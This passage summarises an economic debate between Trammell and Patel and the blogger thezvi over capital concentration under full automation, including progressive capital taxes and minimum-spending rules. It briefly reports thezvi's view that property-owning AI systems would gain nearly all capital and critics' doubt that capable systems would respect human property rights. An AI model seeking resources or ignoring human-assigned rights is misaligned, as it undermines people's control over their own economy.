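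The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but rejects the assumptions. Trammell and Patel assume that people will still own most of the capital and control their own decisions, and that the law will protect property of any size. thezvi expects that AI systems able to own property would end up with nearly all of it, since the best returns would go to systems built to seek them, and that systems unable to own property would find it hard to trade. The post also quotes several critics who doubt that such capable systems would respect property rights that people had assigned. Trammell and Patel make no claim about when full automation will arrive, so their argument is more useful as a guide to what would matter in that world than as a forecast.

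As a remedy, they favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, which would need international agreement because owners can move new investment abroad. They also discuss a minimum rate of spending for individuals, like the rule that makes American charitable foundations spend 5% of their assets each year. They note that foundations can largely get round that rule, and that 5% would have little effect if returns were many times higher.

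A spending minimum would be a payout rule for people, and it would limit how much an agent could hold back, whatever its reasons. thezvi objects that it would cause enormous waste and that nobody could clearly define spending. A rich family that builds a private research laboratory might be consuming, investing or giving its money away, and its agent would have good reason to choose whichever label let it keep the most money.
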